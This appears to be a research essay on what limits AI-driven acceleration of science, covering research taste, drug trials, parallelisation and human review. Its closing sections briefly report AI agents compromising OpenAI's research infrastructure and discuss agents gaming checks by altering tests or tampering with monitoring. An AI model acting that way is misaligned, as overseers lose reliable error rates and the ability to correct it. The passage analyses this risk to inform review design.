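| 50% | 7 times |
| 100% | 4.5 times |

The last row describes someone who has to compare every project with every other. These numbers are limits on how many projects a person can direct, and total output could rise further if each project benefited from unlimited automated work. At σ = 0.5, the cost formula with reallocation gives a ceiling of 400 for a 5% share, because the person makes 20 times as many decisions and each one yields 20 times as much. It is hard to believe that a decision would yield 20 times as much if it was to study the wrong thing.

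OpenAI's research organisation was some way below these limits in mid-August 2026, when it used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. This increase shows how quickly the amount of work per person can grow, although an agent's workday is not equivalent to a researcher's.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues wrote in April that they had far more exciting directions than researchers to work on them. A team that lacks good questions wouldn't have such a backlog, so this counts against the claim that judgment was the scarcest input, at least in that field at that time. By June, Anthropic reported that AI had helped its staff produce far more ideas and tools than they could pursue. How much the choice among them matters depends on how much the options differ. If most are about equally good, a poor choice loses little. If one in a hundred accounts for most of the value,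 choosing well could be worth more than any increase in the number of projects.

### Whether AI can learn research taste

Anthropic also suggests that taste may be "just another AI capability" that systems lack for a while and then acquire, as they did the ability to explain jokes. The strongest support comes from work on predicting which research ideas succeed. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could tell which of two competing ideas from conference papers had performed better on a set of benchmarks. Leading models scored at about chance level, as did GPT-4.1 at first. After the researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search the literature, it got 77% of 1,585 new pairs right.

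They also compared it with 25 researchers on 45 pairs about language processing. The system got 64.4% right, while the majority view of five experts on each pair was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The difference is only seven pairs, and the experts spent about nine minutes on each. On unpublished ideas, which the system could not have seen in training, it got 63.6% right. If people are this poor at predicting which method will work in their own field, that part of judgment is a weak candidate for a lasting bottleneck.

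Predicting which of two methods scores higher is a narrow form of taste, because somebody has already chosen the goal and the benchmarks. Two other projects are closer to the question of which research is worth doing. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (2026) describes a model that learned from citations to judge which of two papers would have more impact, and a second model that used those judgments to propose ideas. The second model's ideas ranked above those of the comparison models for potential impact. But papers on fashionable topics attract citations, as do papers on important ones, so a model trained on citations could make research narrower.

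*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the preferences of experienced researchers. Models had to choose one AI safety research proposal from each of 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77% of the time. Researchers can agree and still be wrong about what will prove useful, so the test measures how well AI imitates their taste more than how good its own taste is.

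Progress has also been uneven across the measurable parts of taste. In TasteVal, models improved quickly at designing experiments but more slowly at predicting their results. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that models have closed half the gap between a naive guess and the best possible prediction, and that on the current trend they would not close 90% of it until 2030.

AI may first learn the parts of research judgment that get the fastest feedback. Scoring a result in TasteVal typically takes under ten minutes, so a company could train a model on thousands of such results. It may take years to learn whether a problem was worth choosing, and each choice happens only once. This is a better version of the argument from sparse data, because it applies to the choice of problems and allows that AI could learn to design experiments. It implies that choosing problems would be one of the last parts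 of research judgment that AI takes over, but it gives no basis for predicting when.

None of these tests had both AI and people choose problems and then compared the results, so it remains unknown how far AI is behind people at choosing them. Kanke proposes giving agents and human researchers the same fixed budget, letting them decide which experiments to fund, and comparing the results.

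## Physical experiments and clinical trials

Somebody still has to run a study, however well a researcher or an AI system chose it. In much of science that means growing cells, breeding animals, building devices or treating patients, and making the thinking easier doesn't by itself speed up any of these.

### Cost, throughput and elapsed time

Physical work can hold research back through its cost, its throughput, and the time each study takes. Suppose a laboratory runs six-month mouse studies and has room for 50 at once, so it finishes 100 a year. A second animal house would double that throughput, but the first result would still take six months. Four studies in a row, each designed around the result of the last, would take two years with either one animal house or two.

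Money can pay for more experiments, but results arrive sooner only if somebody finds a quicker way to get them. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman notes that breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and that some disease models give a useful result only after the animals have aged. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take only 5% of a project's time, then by Amdahl's law, speeding them up can shorten the project by at most 5%.

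Fields differ in how much of their testing is physical. In chip design, as Oettl notes, AI lays out circuits in hours instead of months, but a factory must still make the chips and test their reliability. Software testing is digital, so an AI system can repeat the whole cycle of writing and testing code thousands of times.

### The stages of drug development

Drug development is the best-documented case. A company first looks for a target, usually a protein involved in a disease, and for a compound that acts on it. It then tests the compound in cells and animals before running three phases of trials in people. Phase 1 checks safety and dose, phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works, and phase 3 compares it with an alternative in a larger group.

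The trial sizes and pass rates below come from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator, via AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The average lengths and costs are for non-orphan drugs, which treat common diseases, and come from *Estimating the clinical cost of drug development for orphan versus non-orphan drugs*.

| Phase | People in the trial | Average length | Drugs that move on | Share of expected trial costs |
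|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 100 | 1.7 years | 70% | 11% |
| 2 | up to several hundred | 2.3 years | 33% | 23% |
| 3 | 300 to 3,000 | 2.1 years | 25–30% | 66% |

At these rates, 70 of every 100 candidates reach phase 2, 23 reach phase 3, and 6 or 7 succeed. The cost study puts trial costs at $43 million per drug entering trials and $412 million per approved drug, in 2013 dollars, which implies a success rate nearer 10%. Cost estimates for the whole process are much higher. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, cites a cost of $2.6 billion and a timeline of up to 15 years.

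The three phases add up to about six years, but the health-data company IQVIA (2026) reports that clinical development took a median of 10 years in 2025. The two sources cover different drugs, and part of the difference is time when no trial is running. Drug Store News, citing an earlier edition of IQVIA's figures, reported that these gaps typically took 17 months, and IQVIA says they have since grown by three months. Development times show no sign of an AI speed-up so far. They fell from 9.7 years in 2023 to 8.9 in 2024 before rising again, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2026).

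### If discovery took no time

Suppose a drug takes 12 years to develop, including four years of discovery. If AI cut discovery time to nothing, the drug would take eight years, a 1.5-fold speed-up. The sourced figures are 15 years in total and 10 years of clinical development, which give the same speed-up if only clinical development remains.

That estimate is generous because it combines an upper figure for the total with a median for the trials, and counts everything before the first trial, including the animal studies, as work that AI could eliminate. If the total were 12 years and clinical development took 10 of them, the speed-up would be 1.2.

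Even the factor of 1.5 applies to the wait for one drug, not the number of drugs per year. If companies put 100 candidates a year into trials and six succeed, instant discovery brings each drug to patients several years sooner, but after that, drugs still arrive at six a year. Progress speeds up by a factor of 1.5 only where each drug builds on lessons from the last one.

To get more drugs per year, companies must either run more trials or succeed in a larger share of them. Savings on discovery could pay for more trials. If discovery took 40% of the budget (an illustrative figure), the cost formula with reallocation would give a ceiling of 1.7 at σ = 0 and 2.8 at σ = 0.5. The higher figure holds only if unlimited discovery work also makes each trial more productive, as AI drug companies hope.

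### Better candidates instead of faster trials

At the FDA's rates, about 94% of candidates fail, so AI could greatly increase output by raising the success rate, without shortening any trials. If 12 in 100 candidates succeeded instead of six, the same number of candidates would yield twice as many drugs. If all of them succeeded, they would yield about 16 times as many, so the potential gain is much larger than the factor of 1.5 from instant discovery.

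Drugs for rare diseases, or orphan drugs, show that a high success rate can matter more than speed. In the cost study, their three phases took 11.4 years, nearly twice as long as for other drugs, and each candidate cost more than twice as much to test. But about a third of them succeeded, so the cost per approved drug was $291 million, 29% less than for other drugs. The higher success rate may be due to the diseases rather than good design, since many rare diseases have a single known genetic cause.

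The benefit also depends on which phase improves. The table uses the cost shares for common diseases and holds pass rates in the other phases constant.

| Improvement | Approved drugs per candidate | Approved drugs per dollar spent on trials |
|---|---|---|
| Every drug passes phase 1 | 1.43 times | 1.03 times |
| Phase 2 pass rate doubles | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| Phase 3 pass rate doubles | 2 times | 2 times |

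When more drugs pass an early phase, a company must pay for more of the expensive late trials, most of which still fail, so better results in phase 1 alone are worth very little. Predicting failures before any trial starts would help more. If a company could discard half of the drugs that would fail and keep all those that would succeed, its success rate would rise from 6% to 11%, and it would need only about half as many trials.

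### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold predicts in seconds a protein structure that once took years of bench work to determine. Knowing the structure helps chemists design a compound that fits the protein, but it doesn't show whether acting on that protein will treat the disease or what else the compound will do in the body. Phase 2 trials are the first serious test of whether a drug helps patients, and two thirds of drugs fail them.

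It is too early, though, to tell from industry averages whether AlphaFold has improved success rates. A drug that completed ten years of clinical development in 2025 entered its first trial around 2015, before AlphaFold existed. DeepMind released the widely used version in 2021, so at the current pace most drugs designed with its help will not reach a regulator until the 2030s.

### AI-designed drugs in trials

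No drug discovered or designed by AI had full FDA approval as of October 2026. The table shows three of the most advanced candidates in AIAIAI.FYI's tracker, which its editors last checked in November.

| Drug and condition | What AI did | Results so far | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, psoriasis | Helped assess over 13,000 compounds, alongside physics simulations | Clear or almost clear skin in 69–71% of patients, against 11–13% on placebo | FDA decision in early 2027 |
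| Rentosertib, scarring of the lungs | Proposed both the target and the molecule | Lung capacity up 98.4 mL on the top dose, down 20.3 mL on placebo | Phase 3 results in October 2029 |
| GB-0895, severe asthma | Improved an antibody's binding and how long it lasts | Phase 3 still running | Phase 3 results in late 2028 or early 2029 |

Zasocitinib has the best results, and it also beat a rival drug, Sotyktu, in a direct comparison (Gardner, 2026, *Takeda's $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers' Sotyktu in head-to-head test*). But it is a poor test of AI, because the target was already known and much of the work was conventional physics simulation. The head of research at Nimbus, the company that identified the compound in 2020, rejects the label "first AI-approved drug". The FDA is expected to decide on it in mid-March, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster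 hope in Q1* (2026). By then the compound will have taken about seven years to get through trials and review, even though it passed every phase.

Rentosertib is a better test because generative AI both found the target and designed the molecule. The lung-capacity results come from only 71 patients treated for 12 weeks, too small a group and too short a treatment to settle much. The phase 3 trial began in September 2026 and will treat about 320 patients for a year. The trial registry lists results as expected three years after the start, so each patient's year of treatment is only a third of that time.

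Finding patients accounts for much of the rest. The two phase 3 trials of GB-0895 need 786 people each. AI may have improved the antibody, but the company still expects enrollment to take more than two years, from the first dose in January 2026 to the first half of 2028.

AI-designed drugs have also failed. An AI-identified drug from Verge Genomics for ALS, a fatal nerve disease, never got past an early trial. As a group, these drugs have done somewhat better than others in phase 1, but Bilodeau warns that the advantage might not last in later phases. IQVIA (2026) found a phase 1 success rate of 75% for AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies over the latest three years, compared with the FDA's general figure of about 70%. Companies that use AI may differ from others in ways that affect their results. Even a 100% success rate in phase 1 would increase the number of approved drugs per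 dollar by only 3%.

Primack and Rychlewski (2026) conclude that AI is not yet driving drug development. The claim that AI produces better drug candidates is still plausible, but it depends on pass rates in phase 2 and 3 trials, and too few AI-designed drugs have reached those trials to measure them.

### Laboratories that combine AI and machines

AI systems and automated equipment can shorten preclinical laboratory work much more than clinical trials. Capable, a startup in San Francisco, announced a laboratory that goes from an AI-designed drug to experimental data in 24 hours. Blekhman points out that only one of its six modules, drug design, is AI. The others are computing infrastructure, rapid synthesis, quality control, cell testing and mouse testing. To reach 24 hours, the company built its own animal facility, had its protocols approved in advance and kept veterinarians and researchers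 on standby. It was still hiring engineers to connect its robotic arms and liquid-handling machines.

Blekhman concludes that the speed came from reorganising the laboratory and not from AI. That seems mostly right, but the reorganisation and AI make each other more valuable. If either designing a compound or testing it took a month, speeding up the other step would help little. With a 24-hour laboratory and instant design, a team could in principle learn from a new result every day. However, a one-day test in mice can only detect effects that appear within a day.

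Another system, Robin, from the nonprofit laboratory FutureHouse, proposed a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. It did in hours the reading and analysis that would take a team weeks or months. People ran the experiments. According to a reader's comment on Blekhman's essay, Robin had proposed using fragments of light-sensing cells and cells taken directly from the retina, but the laboratory used beads and a standard cell line instead because they were quicker to get.

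The same reader suggests a good test of such systems. When AI proposes far more candidates than a laboratory can try, the ranking determines which ones the laboratory tests. A team could include two or three low-ranked candidates in each round to see whether the high-ranked ones do better.

Binders are small proteins that attach tightly to a target, and designing one from scratch used to take months. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes Claude designing binders for a variety of targets as well as leading human experts, or better. Two outside companies made and tested the proteins, a step that The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes still takes weeks, whatever the software. If design fell from three months to a day, but making and testing the proteins still took four weeks, the cycle would be about four times as fast, and further progress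 in design would save at most another day.

Better designs can still increase the number of working proteins a laboratory produces. Anthropic puts the typical success rate in the field at 10 to 15%, so a laboratory has to make seven to ten proteins for each working binder. Doubling that rate would produce as many working binders as doubling the laboratory's capacity.

### A search that needed no laboratory

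Research on existing data avoids these delays until researchers want to know what a finding means. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the search. Anthropic's scientists asked Claude agents to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and gave them a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. In 949 sessions over 21.5 hours, without human input, the agents collected about 200,000 groups of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes, and wrote 19 reports for people to read.

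Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues report in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an AI agent reading raw DNA noticed a long row of evenly spaced repeats beside an enzyme gene and a partner gene. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. They explain that ordinary software detects only the features it has been programmed to find, so surveys of this kind ended with experts inspecting the data by eye, and there was far too much data for them to inspect. If agents can do this inspection, they remove a bottleneck.

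The next bottleneck was in the laboratory. Anthropic's scientists found that the repeats produce a set of distinct short RNAs, but they hadn't shown that the enzyme is active or that it acts on those RNAs. In mid-October, more than three weeks after the announcement, Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reported that nobody knew what the system does. Agents can search a database in parallel because each can examine different genes, but working out what an enzyme does usually takes a series of experiments, each depending on the last.

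The finding may also not have been new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work, which he kept in a private Claude account, describes "essentially the same finding". He suspects people guided the search more than Anthropic suggested, but doesn't allege deliberate copying. Anthropic has said it did not train Claude on users' transcripts.

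### Steps that have to wait for earlier results

*The bounded parallelizability of R&D*, by the economist Philip Trammell, examines what the difference between searching and experimenting means for a very large AI workforce. His summary for Epoch AI, *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), explains that a company that doubles all its factories can make twice as many goods by doing everything twice, but two research teams that do the same work produce one discovery between them. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts, have people or machines do them at the same time, and combine the results.

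Standard growth models, including the idea production function, leave this out. They may assume that each extra researcher adds less than the last, but enough researchers could still produce any rate of progress. Trammell replaces the number of researchers with:

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, the amount that current methods can use at once)

This is the σ = 0 case, where the second input is what he calls parallelization technology. This technology includes anything that helps researchers split, coordinate and combine work, such as software for running teams of AI agents.

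His example is doubling the productivity of a robot factory. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it, and test it, several times over. Suppose a research project needs 100,000 hours of work, including 12 month-long experiments that each depend on the one before. Ten researchers who each work 2,000 hours a year would need five years, and fifty could finish in one. A million could do the work in six minutes if they could divide it freely, but the experiments would still take a year.

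AI research also has such chains. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but each training run consists of calculations that need earlier results, and only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens it. Coordination is a separate problem, because a million AI researchers have to come up with different plans, learn from each other's results and combine their work. Copies of one model can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-off gain when they replace people. But the copies also share biases. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. In Anthropic's experiments, agents kept settling on similar methods, which suggests that this problem is real.

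These bottlenecks don't permanently cap progress, because better tools can raise the limit. Trammell distinguishes three cases. If methods for working in parallel improve at least as fast as research input grows, the usual models are right. If they improve more slowly than that, but faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, but later. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

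Nobody has measured which case applies, and Trammell still thinks an explosion is likely. He believes that a shortage of researchers has usually mattered more than the difficulty of having them work in parallel, so past growth is weak evidence about the limit. He suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed period to see when extra agents stop helping. The argument for a limit is strongest in physical research, because faster chips can speed up a chain of calculations but not a year of treatment.

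### Ways round the limit

Simulation can replace a physical test when scientists know the underlying rules well enough. It also lets researchers run tests in parallel instead of one after another, so Trammell's factory could test many improvements at once if it had an accurate simulator. Simulations of how a molecule binds to a protein helped find zasocitinib. Nobody can yet simulate a whole patient accurately enough to replace a trial, and building such a simulator would require a lot of patient data.

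Companies can also run experiments in parallel. If each drug candidate has a 6 or 7% chance of success and they fail independently, a company needs about 36 to have a 90% chance that at least one succeeds. Testing them together takes no longer than testing one, but costs much more. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) recommended running projects in parallel during the early, cheaper stages of development. This suits drug development, since only about eight of the 36 would reach the expensive third phase. The method fails when the candidates share a flaw, such as all acting on a protein that has nothing to do with the disease.

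More effective drugs could make trials smaller. The number of patients needed to detect a benefit falls with the square of its size, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. For a trial like those of GB-0895, that could cut enrolment from over two years to about seven months. But trials must also be large enough to detect rare side effects. A trial of 320 people has only a 27% chance of revealing a side effect that affects one patient in a thousand. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 people.

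Trials can also save time by measuring something that changes sooner than survival. Rentosertib's early trial, for example, measured lung capacity after 12 weeks. But an early measurement can improve without patients being better off in the end.

Automated equipment mainly raises throughput. Robots can work at night and handle more samples, which shortens queues, but they don't make cells grow faster. Automation therefore saves the most time when people and waiting lists, rather than biological processes, cause most of the delay.

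The gaps between trials are probably the easiest part of clinical development to shorten, because no biological process requires them. They fell from 32 months at their pandemic peak in 2022 to 17 before rising again. If they are now about 20 months, eliminating both them and all the time before the first trial would cut a drug's development time from 15 years to 8.3, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Some of the work in these gaps is writing and analysis. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a demonstration in which Claude compared two dosing plans and wrote a study report for regulators in minutes, work that Anthropic said normally takes several days.

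At the same event, Eric Kauderer-Abrams of Anthropic said that AI can't speed up clinical trials. That is probably too pessimistic about preparing trials and recruiting patients. He is right about the treatment itself unless a shorter test can answer the same question, because a trial that follows each patient for a year lasts at least a year.

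## Review, verification and approval

Research results are usually checked before they are used. A colleague reads the code, referees read the paper, or a regulator reads the trial data. People still do most of these checks, and the reason they do determines what could end the bottleneck.

### Why a check stays with people

A person may do a check because AI can't do it, because nobody trusts AI to do it, or because a rule requires a person to do it.

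People can continue to distrust AI reviewers even after the AI becomes capable of doing the job. An AI reviewer might already catch more errors than any engineer, but the company only learns this by comparing its verdicts with the truth in many cases. If the reviewer makes no mistakes in 300 test cases, its real error rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 cases without a mistake. A team that can establish the truth in 20 cases a day would need 150 working days, and by then it would probably have a new model to test.

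A rule requiring review stays in force until someone decides to change it. In Jones's Census Bureau example, officials judge whether researchers' results reveal confidential data. Even if everyone agreed that an AI system could judge this better, the researchers would have to wait for the officials until the Bureau changed its procedure.

Many checks still require a person for more than one reason. The rule requiring one often exists because people distrust AI, so good evidence that AI is reliable may persuade someone to change the rule, but this can take years. A forecast that better models will remove a check also has to account for any other reasons to keep a person there.

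### How far review limits output

Suppose a piece of work once took a person ten hours, but AI now does it and a person needs only one hour to review it. A full-time reviewer can approve ten pieces in the time one used to take. In general, if review takes a fraction r of the time the work once took, and nothing else takes human time, output per reviewer can rise by at most a factor of 1/r.

The calculation for review is the same as for steering AI agents, and both take up the same researcher's hours. A researcher who needs 5% of the original time to steer a piece of work and 10% to review it can handle at most 6.7 times as much work as before.

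Rejected work lowers the limit, because it takes time to review and produces nothing. If a fraction q passes, the limit is q/r.

| Review time as a share of the original work (r) | Limit if everything passes | Limit if half passes | Limit if one in ten passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 2% | 50 | 25 | 5 |

Below 1, people would get more done by doing the work themselves.

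The limit applies to each reviewer, so a team's output depends on how many people may review. If ten engineers used to write code and all ten become reviewers, the team's output can rise tenfold at r = 10%, but it can only double if just two of them have the authority to approve changes. Any AI work beyond the limit makes the review queue longer.

### Code review at Anthropic

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Unless engineers now work longer hours, they spend at most an eighth as much time on each line as they did then, including time spent directing Claude. Anthropic says that counting lines almost certainly overstates the real gain.

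Anthropic warns that human review "will become the bottleneck" if people can't read code as fast as Claude writes it, and later in the same document says this has already begun. A similar shift happened in computer security. Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software in a few weeks, and patching them became the bottleneck.

The company responded with an automated Claude reviewer that reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. The checks in place at the time had missed all of these bugs.

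But the test is poor evidence for removing human reviewers. Two thirds of the bugs in it would still have reached users. It also covers only bugs that people missed, so it doesn't show how many of the bugs people catch would get past Claude. Anthropic doesn't report how many false alarms Claude raises, and each one takes up an engineer's time.

AI has removed some queues more completely. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Trust is probably less of a problem here, because a researcher can often see at once whether a broken experiment now runs.

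### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has gone furthest in handing checks to machines, but in February 2026 AI-written proofs still depended on human referees. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) presents a model's attempts at ten research problems and notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, after outside mathematicians had checked the argument.

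The local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991, concerns how long waves can stay sharply focused. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), OpenAI obtained its proof on 18 October and finished a version the next day in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Checking the logic took a day, but OpenAI then spent a week consulting outside experts about how to release the result, which it published on 26 October.

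The time such checks take is falling quickly. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that Anthropic's agents needed 11 days in September to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. It also describes Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. He announced it in 2013, had to repair it, and ended up with more than 500 pages. A computer check confirmed it in November 2026.

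When Lean accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Scientific American wrote that Lean's acceptance of OpenAI's proof about the equations of fluid flow "all but guarantees its correctness". But Lean doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, so a person still has to compare the two.

That comparison can be quick. One release of ten results lists its main theorems in a separate file, so someone checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages, as noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* explains. If a page takes half an hour and a statement takes an hour, review time falls from about 125 hours to 12, and the 1/r limit rises tenfold. Obscure definitions would take longer to check.

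The formal statement may also cover less than the paper does. In December 2026, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by finding a space that has the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. Lean accepted the proof for one such space. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the six accompanying papers go further, including an argument that infinitely many such spaces exist.

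Even a complete check doesn't help readers understand a proof. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, a specialist describes a paper that spends pages on routine setup and then introduces its crucial idea without comment in Section 4. He writes that the existence of a Lean proof "doesn't give me any understanding". Lean also doesn't check whether a paper credits earlier work. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* complains that one of the company's papers closely resembles a passage in an older article it doesn't cite.

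How much this slows research depends on how the result will be used. Another AI system can use a Lean-checked theorem immediately, even if no one understands it. But if people want to apply the proof's method to a different problem, someone has to work out why it succeeded. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls the October manuscripts "raw research data" and describes asking experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to study them. One result disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how hard certain logic problems are, on which hundreds of papers depend. Two of the three shepherds for that result had helped to formulate the hypothesis, and few people have that kind of expertise.

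### Papers and referees

Most AI-assisted research has no equivalent of Lean, and even in mathematics many results have no formal proof. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published more than 700 manuscripts on 372 open problems. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42% and said nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI warned that "some of the unformalized results could have issues" (quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection*, 2026).

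Signal Desk's *'Pure insanity'* (2026) reports that within two days, more than a dozen of the 700 manuscripts had been revised and OpenAI had removed three over a sign error. Repairs are normal at the frontier of mathematics, as Leech and colleagues note, but mathematicians don't normally receive so many manuscripts at once.

Leech and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If a specialist then needs two weeks to referee a manuscript, at $100 an hour, the check costs $8,000, or 89% to 99% of the total cost of a result that people can rely on. At that speed, the roughly 420 manuscripts without a formal proof would take one person over 17 years of full-time work. Dividing the work among many referees helps only if enough people know the relevant field.

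Unchecked results can also depend on other unchecked results. The collection includes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same collection, which were still unconfirmed when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three were right would be about 86%. Referees therefore save the most effort by first checking the results that others build on.

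In peer review, the scientists who write papers also referee each other's work. If everyone tripled their output, like the AI adopters in Hao and colleagues' analysis, and journals kept the same number of referees per paper, each scientist would have to write three times as many reviews. They would then have to spend three times as long reviewing, or a third as long on each review. AI could make reviewing faster, though, and tripling is only a guess about the effect of wider AI use.

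The human checks that AI might replace aren't perfect. While formalising the classification of finite simple groups, the startup Axiom Math found 96 errors in 47 published papers, according to Quanta Magazine. All were minor and correctable, but referees had missed them. AI formalisation has failed too. A paper from Meta in May claimed to formalise 26 textbooks but was full of errors. A journal deciding how much to trust an AI referee should compare its mistakes with those of human referees.

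### Drug approval

Drug approval is the clearest case of a check that people still do because a rule requires it. A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the law requires substantial evidence from adequate and well-controlled trials. Since 1997, one such trial plus confirmatory evidence can be enough. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept a company's application for review. It then aims to decide on approval within ten months, or six for drugs that get priority.

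In June 2025 the FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa, which helps them read and summarise documents. That month it also announced a voucher programme that aims to decide on selected drugs in one to two months. The programme's main change is that experts from different offices review an application together instead of passing it from one office to the next. An AI assistant may make the reading faster, but the agency still had to decide to set a shorter target.

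For now, faster review would shorten the whole process only slightly. If a drug takes 14 years to reach the FDA and review takes another year, cutting review to two months speeds up development by a factor of 1.06. If AI reduced the first 14 years to four, the same cut would speed up development by a factor of 1.2.

A regulator's requirements determine how many trials a company must run and how long they last, and producing this evidence usually takes far longer than reviewing it. The approval bottleneck therefore depends partly on how much uncertainty the regulator chooses to accept. A regulator could save years by accepting a smaller trial or an earlier measurement of benefit, but it would then know less about rare or delayed harms. Anthropic notes that greater intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use.

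### OpenAI's August 2026 restriction

A restriction OpenAI placed on its own research shows how work can move when approval is missing. In July 2026, the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used in training, restored it with tighter controls, and paused one type of training on its latest models for two weeks. On 7 August, preliminary evidence suggested that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, so the company restricted Astra to more secure environments.

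Over the following week, chip use fell a further 59.2% for Astra-class models and rose 17.2% for other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the chips in the analysis and that total use fell by about 2%.

OpenAI moved the chips quickly because it had other useful work for them. It would have had nowhere to move them if every project had to pass the same check, for example if the security rule had covered all the company's models. Chips are also easier to reassign than people, since an engineer can't become a qualified drug reviewer in a week.

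The data cover only one week and one type of training, reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. They measure chip use, not research output. Output from this type of training would have fallen by about 2% if the redirected chips were as productive as before, by about 9% if they were half as productive, and by 15% if the substitute work was worthless. The total also doesn't show how much the work on Astra itself slowed.

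More capable AI tightened this restriction, because OpenAI imposed it in response to signs of what Astra could do. OpenAI chose to lift a related restriction on 28 August, when it restarted a large training run that it had paused until new safety and security requirements were in place.

### The price of checking less

An organisation that can't find more reviewers can check only a sample of the work. Suppose that AI makes an error in 5% of pieces, that a reviewer catches 90% of the errors in the pieces they read, and that reviewing a piece takes 10% of the time a person once needed to produce it (r = 10%). A reviewer can then read 1,000 pieces in the time a person once needed to produce 100.

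| Share of the work that a person reviews | Pieces released or sent back | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 5 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 55 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 455 |

The reviewer always reads 1,000 pieces and so catches 45 errors in every row. Reviewing a tenth of the work instead of all of it yields 8,550 more correct pieces but lets through 450 more errors, so it is worthwhile only if one error does less harm than 19 correct pieces do good. That may well be true of exploratory code that a researcher will run once and throw away, but it is unlikely to be true of a drug's safety analysis.

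Automated checks improve these numbers but don't remove the trade-off. If an AI reviewer first caught a third of all errors, 303 would get through in the bottom row instead of 455. That is still about 60 times as many as when a person reads everything. Adding a second AI reviewer that also catches a third of errors would reduce the share missed from 67% to 44% if the two were independent, but would not reduce it at all if they had the same blind spots.

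These calculations also assume that errors are as common in the unread work as in the sample. That is reasonable for honest mistakes but not for an agent that cheats, for example by altering the test that checks its work, which can lower the recorded error rate while the real one rises. In July, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Tests and monitoring often run on the same infrastructure as the work they check, so a compromise like this could let agents tamper with them.

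A mistaken estimate of the error rate does more harm as the volume of work grows. At 100 pieces a month, the difference between a 1% and a 5% error rate is four errors, which colleagues might find when they use the results. At 10,000 pieces it is 400, and other agents may have built on many of them before anyone notices. Reviewers can reduce this risk by choosing their sample only after the work is finished and by rerunning the tests on a system that the agents can't access. Both precautions take time, which raises r.

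## What happens when the automated share keeps growing

The ceiling on the speed-up rises as machines take over more tasks. At σ = 0.5, halving the human share of tasks quadruples the ceiling. The speed of research over a decade or more therefore depends on how quickly the human share shrinks, and on whether faster research makes it shrink faster.

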